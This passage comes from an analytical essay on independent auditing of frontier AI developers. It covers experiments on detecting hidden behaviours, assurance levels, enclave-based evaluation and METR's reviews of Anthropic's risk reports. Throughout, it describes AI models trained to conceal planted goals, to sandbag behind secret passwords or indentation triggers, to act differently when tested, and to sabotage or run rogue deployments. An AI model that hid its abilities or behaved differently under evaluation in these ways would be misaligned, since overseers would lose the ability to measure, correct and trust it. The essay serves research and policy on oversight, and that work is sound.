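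In AuditBench, a much larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

| Tools the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
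|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. All three black-box tools needed the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts. Without it, the tools did no better than chat, partly because the agent used them badly or not at all.

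One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. When the agent made some of the models with this behaviour write the user's side of the conversation, they wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour from there. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on those models.

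White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker secrecy training. On models with stronger secrecy training, the tools slightly lowered the agent's average success. They often produced misleading or confusing evidence. For example, the "honesty" tool made models output false confessions of faults, and the agent wasted time on those. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than about two percentage points.

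These results are bad for the current tools, but they don't show that ordinary chat access is enough. Most users of a commercial chatbot can't write the opening of its reply or make it produce the user's next message. An auditor whose contract provides only for "black-box access" might not be able to do so either, so the contract should list both options. They would reveal very little of a developer's confidential information compared with access to the weights.

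### When the model's explanations are unreliable

A black-box tool can succeed because the model's outputs more or less reveal what the auditor is looking for. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested what access to internals adds when they don't, using 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For instance, a model might break a safety policy only when logging was off. Some models gave the true rule when prompted for a reason, some had no training in producing explanations, and some confidently cited irrelevant factors.

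An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one extra source of information, and had to predict the rest. The results were:

| Extra information | Truthful explanations | No explanation training | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Best gradient-based tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

When the explanations were truthful, asking for them was the best method. When they were missing or misleading, the gradient-based tool added about four or five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the other tools that read internals gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients track which facts drive the decision, while most other tools mainly detect which facts the input mentions.

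They also proved a limit on how much any such tool can help:

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^{\star}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^{\star}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}^{\star}$ is the best achievable accuracy given the information in brackets. $D$ is the set of decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ is the model's explanation and $W$ is the white-box tool's output. $I$ measures how much information $W$ adds about the model's decision $Y$ on a new input $X$, beyond what the auditor already knows. If $I$ is zero, the tool can't improve accuracy. If $I$ is 0.02, the tool can improve accuracy by at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points.

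Access to internals therefore helps an auditor most when a model's answers are least trustworthy, which is also when an audit matters most. But the gain was only four or five points, the rules were very simple, and the models had only about two billion weights. These results give no evidence that an auditor could read a complicated motive directly from the internals of a leading model.

### What fine-tuning adds

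Fine-tuning did better than reading activations in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, which was about detecting *sandbagging*, or hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to decide which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

The red team made two of the models underperform under certain conditions. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on many tasks unless its input began with a secret password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, when the list of available tools used the usual four-space indentation, and worked normally when it used two spaces. The red team also gave two of the other models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

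In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but it couldn't use gradients or fine-tune. It judged only Oak correctly. It was at least 90% confident that each of the three innocent models was sandbagging, including one that was a copy of the team's trusted reference model with added layers that did nothing. It recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release.

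White-box access gave the blue team better evidence about Cedar. The team had trained *probes*, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of dishonesty in the activations, and these gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. But the probes also reacted to the double negatives, so the team couldn't tell that they were right about Cedar and didn't rely on them.

In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question restored its hidden abilities, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team also became less suspicious of one model that was not sandbagging. But it ran out of time to try this training on the hacking challenges, and wrongly became less suspicious of Oak. The team's final score was two out of five. Later analysis showed that the same training would have raised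 Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have been enough for the team to detect the sandbagging.

Fine-tuning also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been. This matters less if the auditor only wants to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even if they haven't detected any. An auditor could also fine-tune a model before measuring a dangerous ability. That seems to be the best-supported reason in these experiments for requesting more than black-box access. However, fine-tuning may be less effective at bringing out hidden abilities that nobody deliberately locked behind a password.

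Fine-tuning can also make a model describe its own habits. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave nearly 600 copies of a model different known behaviours. They then trained one small set of extra weights that, when added to any of the copies, made it report what it had learned. On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best tool that reads or changes activations. (Sheshadri and colleagues' figure of 58% for text completion suggests that the lead over black-box tools may be very small.)

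The adapter also got a replica of the model with the hidden objective to report 16 of its 52 odd behaviours, compared with two without the adapter, but the replica never mentioned the objective itself. The adapter was much worse at exposing behaviours that were in the original model before the researchers copied it. In two such cases it exposed the behaviour 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the behaviour after copying. An auditor examining a developer's main model would often face this harder case, with no earlier version known to be free of the flaw.

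### Planted flaws and real ones

The researchers in all these comparisons planted the flaws themselves, usually by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. This can leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which makes white-box tools look better than they are. In an earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box tools did unrealistically well at finding the secret word, so the team retrained the affected models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that a tool's performance can vary enormously with the method of planting the flaw. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) acknowledges that it's unclear whether gains on planted flaws carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

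Artificial flaws can also be harder to find than real ones. The UK red team trained its models to fool testers. A model that began sandbagging on its own might reason about it in its chain of thought, where an auditor could read it. But the red team wasn't allowed to train its models against probes, which probably made the probes more effective.

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training an oracle on a model that holds a secret can give the oracle a blind spot for that secret. An auditor who used a developer's own oracle would therefore need to know how the developer had trained it.

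Expensive tools may not be necessary. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes an agent that searched a database of activations stored alongside the text that produced them. Current trained tools found little of significance beyond what this kind of search could recover from their training data. The agent still needed activations, so the result supports using cheaper tools but doesn't support reducing access. An auditor with a multi-year contract could reasonably ask for access to internals now, in case better tools appear before the contract ends.

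Few of these experiments address what happens when a model recognises a test. Taylor and colleagues note that leading models can behave differently when they detect an evaluation, but most of the planted behaviours didn't depend on whether the model suspected an audit. Access to internals could reveal suspicion that chat can't, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down. Anthropic used its natural language autoencoder to look for such suspicion, and found signs of it in fewer than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. An auditor could compare that rate with the rate during its own tests, and give less weight to good behaviour in the tests if their rate was much higher.

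Planted flaws are still useful for testing an audit before anyone relies on it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own pre-release audit this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared the two they had not. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so they were much easier to catch than Cedar. An outside auditor could ask a developer for a similar trial that includes some well-hidden flaws. Someone other than the developer should choose the flaws, because the developer could pick ones that the auditor's limited access was sure to reveal.

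## The proposal to tie AI auditors' access to levels of assurance

An auditor negotiating a contract has to decide how much access a given conclusion needs. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in access, duration and strength of conclusion. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to run policy research at OpenAI. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that Brundage had just founded AVERI, a non-profit that argues for outside audits of leading AI developers. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, wrote that the institute wasn't trying to become the industry's auditor, though it planned some trial audits.

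The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor trusts the developer. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly believes what the developer says, while at AAL-4 the auditor assumes the developer will cheat if it can.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | When the authors thought it would be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited assurance) | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
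| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough guesses, and the last two dates assumed that large investments would begin soon. Even the highest figures wouldn't be unusual for a corporate monitorship, since the UAW has paid its monitor's firm about $5 million a year.

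### What the auditor gets at each level

For an AAL-1 audit, the developer lets the auditor query several versions of one system, see the chain of thought and the logits, and switch the safety filters on and off. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access, although the chain of thought and logits make it grey-box by their definitions. The auditor also gets an overview of the safeguards, an organisation chart, some interviews about who reports to whom, and signed statements about how the developer trained the model.

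That should be enough to find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, safeguards that plainly don't work, and obvious gaps between the developer's policies and its paperwork, but not abilities that take skill to bring out, training runs the developer hasn't mentioned, or anything it is hiding. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

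At AAL-2, the auditor spends months examining several of the developer's main systems, with grey-box access and the ability to remove every safeguard. The developer supplies samples of its training and testing logs, some of its training data, and records of how it used its computing power. It also provides records of past incidents and important decisions, and its unredacted *safety cases*, which are documents arguing that a system is safe enough. The auditor interviews staff from several departments, repeats some of the developer's tests, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers are using.

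An AAL-2 auditor should be able to notice sloppy work, a policy that staff ignore, or a developer that reports only its best results. But the auditor looks at samples and assumes they are representative, so it could still miss a hidden training run or a long-running deception.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 if the industry invested in protecting trade secrets and standardizing methods. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced an AAL-2 audit, though one could have taken place under a confidential contract. A contract for an AAL-2 audit should also let the auditor fine-tune the model, which the paper's summary of AAL-2 doesn't mention. In the UK AI Security Institute's game, fine-tuning did more than reading activations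 to expose a sandbagging model.

An AAL-3 auditor stays for years and has white-box access to every model, access to all the training data, and the right to examine any system, process or decision. The auditor can interview anyone relevant and has continuous access to internal messages about safety and security. To look for undeclared training runs, they use *compute accounting*, which means adding up the developer's chip time and looking for any that no known project explains. This should expose most concealment, unless the developer has tampered with the monitoring equipment or several parties are colluding.

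AAL-4 is for situations where even that much trust isn't justified. Several independently chosen teams inspect buildings at short notice, offer rewards to whistleblowers, and take apart sample chips to check for tampering. Cryptographic logs record what the hardware did, and the developer can't alter them without detection. Brundage and colleagues think audits like this could one day verify compliance with a safety agreement between the United States and China. An AAL-4 audit should catch even fairly small hidden training runs, but it could miss a method of evasion that nobody has thought of.

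The auditor needs all this access to the organisation because it could assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. A developer might have a well-behaved public chatbot and a riskier model that only its staff use. It might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Or it might guard its public interface carefully but store its weights insecurely, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had tested.

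Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to widen their enquiries during an audit, since some problems only emerge then. That's a fair point, but the UAW's monitor had a similar freedom and used it to pursue a wide range of quarrels. It would be reasonable to require auditors who want to widen the scope to write down the evidence that prompted the change.

The proposal's main weakness is that it grades audits largely by their inputs, such as the auditor's access. White-box tools sometimes made an auditing agent less successful in the experiments, so an auditor with AAL-3 access may still lack the evidence for an AAL-3 conclusion.

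### An invented example: the agent that doesn't pay bribes

Suppose Marrowby, an invented developer, sells an AI agent that buys supplies for other companies, and claims that the agent doesn't pay bribes.

In a four-week AAL-1 audit, the auditor could simulate 2,000 purchases in which a bribe would help. In one, a customs officer might hint that $200 would release a delayed shipment. The auditor could turn off the filter that screens payments, to find out whether the model refuses by itself, and read the chain of thought for signs that it considered paying. If the agent pays no bribes in $n$ independent trials, the highest bribery rate $p$ that fits the result at 95% confidence is given by:

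$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 2,000 trials without a bribe, the agent could still pay one in up to about 0.15% of such situations, or 150 times a year if it met 100,000 of them. Even this limit assumes that the simulations resemble real purchases and that the agent doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

At AAL-2, the auditor could rerun some of Marrowby's own bribery tests and read its incident records. One record might show that the agent paid a port official a $400 "expediting fee". An interview with the product team might reveal that Marrowby had decided not to count such fees as bribes. A sample of the training data might show that Marrowby had rewarded the agent for getting goods delivered on time, with no penalty for how it did so. Brundage and colleagues' list for AAL-2 includes only training and testing logs, so the auditor should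 also ask for deployment logs, which would show real payments.

With AAL-3 access, the auditor could search all the payment records, examine every version of the agent and notice when an update changed its behaviour. The auditor might find that Marrowby had built a version without the payment filter for one mining company, which an AAL-2 auditor could easily have missed. An AAL-4 auditor would also consider whether Marrowby had altered its logs or was running an unfiltered copy on undeclared computers, though few customers would pay for that much certainty about a purchasing tool.

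An auditor could miss some bribes at any level of assurance. If the agent approves an inflated invoice and the supplier passes the extra money to an official, Marrowby's logs show an ordinary purchase. To trace the money, the auditor would need the accounts of Marrowby's customers and their suppliers. Marrowby doesn't control those, so it could promise only its best efforts to get them, as SQM did with its vendors.

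### Protecting secrets and dealing with refusals

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to handle sensitive material in secure evaluation environments. The auditor can run tests there but can't take the model away, and the developer can't watch or influence the tests. They also suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops that the developer supplies. But a developer that monitors the laptops could work out what the auditor is looking for, which conflicts with the aim of keeping tests private.

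Another idea comes from company mergers, in which a *clean team* can study both companies' confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A developer could similarly show its most sensitive training methods to two or three auditors who do no work for its competitors. It could also split the audit so that no single auditor sees everything.

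If the two sides disagree about the scope or burden of a request, Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to step in quickly so that the dispute doesn't delay the audit. This improves on SQM's agreement, under which prosecutors could leave a dispute about withheld documents unresolved. But a mediator can only help the two sides agree. For disputes that remain, the paper suggests arbitration, possibly by a new body that would supervise AI auditors, like the one that supervises the accounting firms that audit US public companies. Until such a body exists, the contract should name an arbitrator and give them a deadline of a few days.

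When a developer refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an *adverse inference*, which normally means assuming the missing evidence would have counted against the developer. The two financial-auditing standards they cite as precedents are milder. An accountant who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, but doesn't conclude that the missing figures are false.

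The accountants' approach seems better for most refusals. If Marrowby withheld its payment logs, the auditor could fairly report that it couldn't confirm the claim about bribes. It could fairly report that the agent probably pays bribes only if Marrowby could easily have provided the logs and had no plausible reason not to.

The paper lists privacy law, trade-secret protection and export controls among the legal limits on access, but it doesn't appear to discuss attorney-client privilege. This is a serious gap because incident records and board minutes often contain legal advice, and showing them to an auditor can waive the privilege. Privilege should count as an adequate justification for withholding the advice, provided that the developer supplies the underlying facts in another form, as Toyota's agreement required. Otherwise the developer would have to either accept a damaging audit report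 or risk having the advice used against it in a lawsuit.

Evaluators have started to standardize their contracts. METR, AVERI, RAND and five other organisations formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum terms for evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, the evaluator's pay can't depend on the results, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The evaluator chooses the methods, including what to measure and what counts as success. Readers should also learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, and any limits on access and publication.

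That description doesn't guarantee any particular depth of access. But a reader who knows that an evaluator never saw the chain of thought can give the results less weight, and a developer that routinely limits access will find that harder to hide.

### Why developers want to share less

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the forum's members, which are leading AI developers, approach outside testing. They see it as a supplement to their own testing, and choose when and how deeply outsiders test based on what they expect to be most useful. The forum recommends giving assessors only "the minimum information necessary" and protecting trade secrets such as training data and weights. An assessor checking a developer's results may need the developer's documents and enough access to the model to repeat some tests. An assessor applying new methods usually needs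 more time with the model, and might benefit from a version with less safety training.

Developers worry most about theft of the weights, since every auditor with a copy gives thieves another target. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. The forum wants assessors to prove that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any. That demand is reasonable, but small organisations would struggle to meet it. Apollo Research, for example, had only about 15 to 20 staff at the start of 2026 and could not reasonably be expected to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

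The forum also cautions that repeating a test exactly may reveal techniques that the developer wants to keep from its rivals, and that a detailed description of a safeguard can help people get around it. It thinks that few outside organisations can yet do rigorous and secure assessments. Brundage and colleagues add a concern that the forum doesn't raise, that auditors who work for several developers might carry secrets from one to another. This could happen without any ill intent, because someone who has seen how one company solved a problem can't easily forget it when another company has the same problem.

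These are good reasons to control what auditors copy and where they work next, but much weaker reasons to stop an auditor from running tests on the weights inside the developer's own building. The "minimum" also depends on who decides what is necessary. Apple thought its monitor was asking for far more than he needed, and the judge mostly disagreed. If the developer decides, the auditor is unlikely to find a problem that the developer has overlooked or would prefer to leave alone.

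Some evaluators think they need to see more than finished models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal that Apollo published in July 2026. Apollo worries that a model could start scheming partway through training, then learn to hide it or lose the visible signs before anyone outside the developer tests it. It therefore wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions of the model, training data and the developer's responses to warning signs. Large volumes of a model's raw reasoning could reveal a lot about how the developer trained it, so Apollo proposes that assessors work on machines the developer controls, with a limit on how fast data can leave them.

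### Hiding the tests and the model from each other

Auditors also have reason to keep their tests secret. If an auditor sends test questions through a developer's ordinary interface, the developer can see them and could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. The developer could prevent this by sending the auditor the model's weights, but developers almost never do. *Mutual privacy* avoids the problem by hiding the tests from the developer and the model from the auditor.

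It relies on a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Before sending anything in, each side needs to know what software the enclave is running. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes this check, called remote attestation. The computer's chip measures the software and signs the measurements with a secret key that can't leave the chip. Each side compares the signed measurements with those of the software it approved. If someone has changed the software, the measurements won't match.

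The developer and the auditor each submit a program, approve the other's, and agree who will receive the results. They then send in the encrypted weights and questions. The enclave runs the model on the questions and releases only what they agreed to share.

The programs can contain trade secrets of their own. MINT Research describes a partial solution from OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for these tests. Each side can black out parts of its program, and an automatic check confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can reach the network. The auditor can then accept code it can't read, because that code can't pass on the questions.

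Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried OpenMined's software in 2024, but without using any secret material. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public biology dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

The first trials with real secrets followed in August 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced that Google DeepMind had worked with AVERI, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and others to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way. The model was fast and cheap, and had been generally available for 13 months. AVERI used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an organisation that produces AI benchmarks. The Singapore institute used its own questions about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined, neither evaluator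 could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

The trials showed that the method can work on a commercial model, but they fell short of the full design. MINT Research lists several limitations:

- Some of Google's code remained hidden without passing the automatic check. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- The enclave was on Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check it for themselves.
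- The model fitted on a single chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and the project's next goal is to run enclaves across clusters.
- AVERI gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a safety score. Outsiders therefore learned about the method and nothing about how safe the model was.

The second limitation matters most for the assurance levels, because an auditor who suspected Google of cheating would have to rely partly on Google to rule it out. That may be acceptable at AAL-1 or AAL-2, where the auditor doesn't claim to detect sophisticated deception, but it wouldn't be at AAL-4. Using hardware and verification services that neither side controls would reduce that reliance.

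Speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle, since measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia suggest that the encryption adds less than 5% to the computing needed. The legal agreements and code reviews were the expensive part, and standard contracts could presumably make them cheaper. AVERI took no payment for its work. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of models from several, including Google DeepMind.

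So far, enclaves have given evaluators a more private form of black-box access. In principle, the developer and the auditor could also approve a program that reads activations or fine-tunes the model. But an auditor following up a strange result may want to run a new program every hour, and the developer would have to approve each one. Enclaves also don't help with documents and interviews. Marrowby's auditor could use one to hide the 2,000 simulated purchases, but would still have to ask somebody about the $400 fee.

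## METR's reviews of AI companies' risk reports

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed several of Anthropic's *risk reports* since 2025. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR usually describes what Anthropic showed it and what Anthropic was allowed to remove from the published review. These descriptions are good evidence of how much access a developer will give when no court is involved.

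### The pilot review of 2025

Anthropic wrote its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little *sabotage risk*, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison the training data of its successors.

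On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full draft of its pilot sabotage risk report, with its proposed redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the other material the team received, including a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 hadn't crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4.

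METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions and asked it to confirm or deny each one. These included that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, and that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging such abilities. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, presumably so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR completed only one interview before it finished the review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's account and the company's answers.

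The checklist did turn up one mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An auditor who had accepted the first answer would have trusted the chain of thought too much.

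Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models, but METR couldn't directly verify them. SQM's corporate monitor could have demanded the records behind such estimates.

Anthropic decided what to redact from its report and asked METR to comment publicly on those decisions. METR thought the redactions were small and justified, since they covered details that could help competitors, such as how Anthropic filters training data. Volkswagen redacted some documents before its monitor saw them, whereas METR could read the text Anthropic had redacted and judge whether it mattered. METR concluded that, of the redacted material, only the computing estimates and some details of how the models differed had affected its assessment.

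Under a non-disclosure agreement, METR had to submit its review to Anthropic before publication. They informally agreed that Anthropic would check the review for leaked secrets and would not judge METR's conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes.

METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review had listed six significant and 17 minor problems. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had improved its report. METR still thought that Opus 4 could in theory act on bad goals with little or no deliberation, without writing incriminating reasoning.

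### Two reviews that Anthropic could veto

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR also saw another internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic and reveal little to the public about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with fairly little downside.

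The private answers changed some of METR's criticisms. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. After Anthropic told METR more about the results, including that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the published score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

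Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto its publication. METR had the right to say whether anything had been redacted, and it disclosed that it had reworded one minor point to reveal less about changes in training. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared. That would have made a veto more embarrassing, but the public still wouldn't have learned what the review found.

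METR again agreed with the conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An AI auditor who has to report before a model's release can't use that kind of evidence.

METR published one review of Anthropic's February draft and another of the revised report from March, and recommended that people read the first review. Other auditors should also publish reviews of both versions. If they publish only a review of the corrected report, readers can't tell how reliable the developer's account was before an outsider checked it.

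In the spring METR reviewed the part of a broader Anthropic risk report that dealt with the danger that AI could take over scientific research, especially AI research. Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes a private supplement containing the survey questions, details of how Anthropic had followed up with participants, an internal review and some internal data on the pace of AI research. Anthropic again had a veto, but this time required no redactions.

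The supplement was useful because the survey was weak. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools. Five participants had at first given answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic had then contacted them to clarify. Anthropic told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question after being contacted, so METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

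The lowest probability participants could choose was "<50% chance", so 15 people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as 15 who each thought it was 1%. METR also worried that employees would give more reassuring answers in a direct conversation with the company than in a survey. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

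METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's original report was inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. To find the problems with the survey, METR needed the questions and a record of who had answered what, which is the sort of evidence corporate monitors routinely ask for. Access to the model's weights wouldn't have exposed those problems.

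### The misalignment review of October 2026

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less information for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report and described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither, although METR made small wording changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

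METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This time the unredacted text made Anthropic look worse, because it included examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to leave these examples out of the public version, but without METR the public would have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

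METR reached much the same conclusion in all four reviews, but it increasingly relied on reasons other than Anthropic's own case, such as the models' limited capabilities and the lack of incidents. Those reasons will weaken as models improve. If Anthropic's evidence doesn't improve too, METR may eventually have to report that it can't tell whether the risk is low.

### Four companies at once

In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the results of a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents that the companies used internally could start a *rogue deployment*, in which the agents keep running without the company's permission. The companies agreed to the terms in contracts, answered questionnaires, and gave METR access to internal models and their chains of thought.

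According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a computer-generated summary, METR first wrote private reports, and the companies could redact information from them. A company could also leave the exercise without METR telling anyone, but none had the right to approve the final text. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them very hard to stop.

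METR also stated that, except where the report said otherwise, no redacted information from any of the companies had been important to its conclusions. This is more informative than a list of redactions, because cutting 50 passages that had no influence on a conclusion does less damage than cutting the one it depends on. Only someone who has read all the redacted passages can tell which has happened.

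The right to withdraw confidentially is harder to defend, because a company that disliked its private report could apparently have left without the public ever knowing it had joined. METR may have needed to offer this right to persuade competitors to take part in a pilot. An AI auditor could compromise by letting companies withdraw confidentially only until they have seen any findings, and reserving the right to disclose later withdrawals.

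### METR inside Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got Anthropic equipment and workspace and could use internal tools. Anthropic encouraged its own employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

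Dmytro Syzov (2026) of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that under the new terms Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, information covered by attorney-client privilege, and details of its models' architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

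Legal advice can lose its privilege as soon as METR reads it, so redacting it afterward may be too late. Anthropic therefore has a reason to keep such advice off the systems that METR can search.

Embedded evaluators also become targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive either time, and it has since spent more on security. This risk should be lower if evaluators work on Anthropic's own equipment, because less confidential information needs to leave the company.

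#### A finding without most of its evidence

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

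For this work, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, rather than only the narrow categories it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

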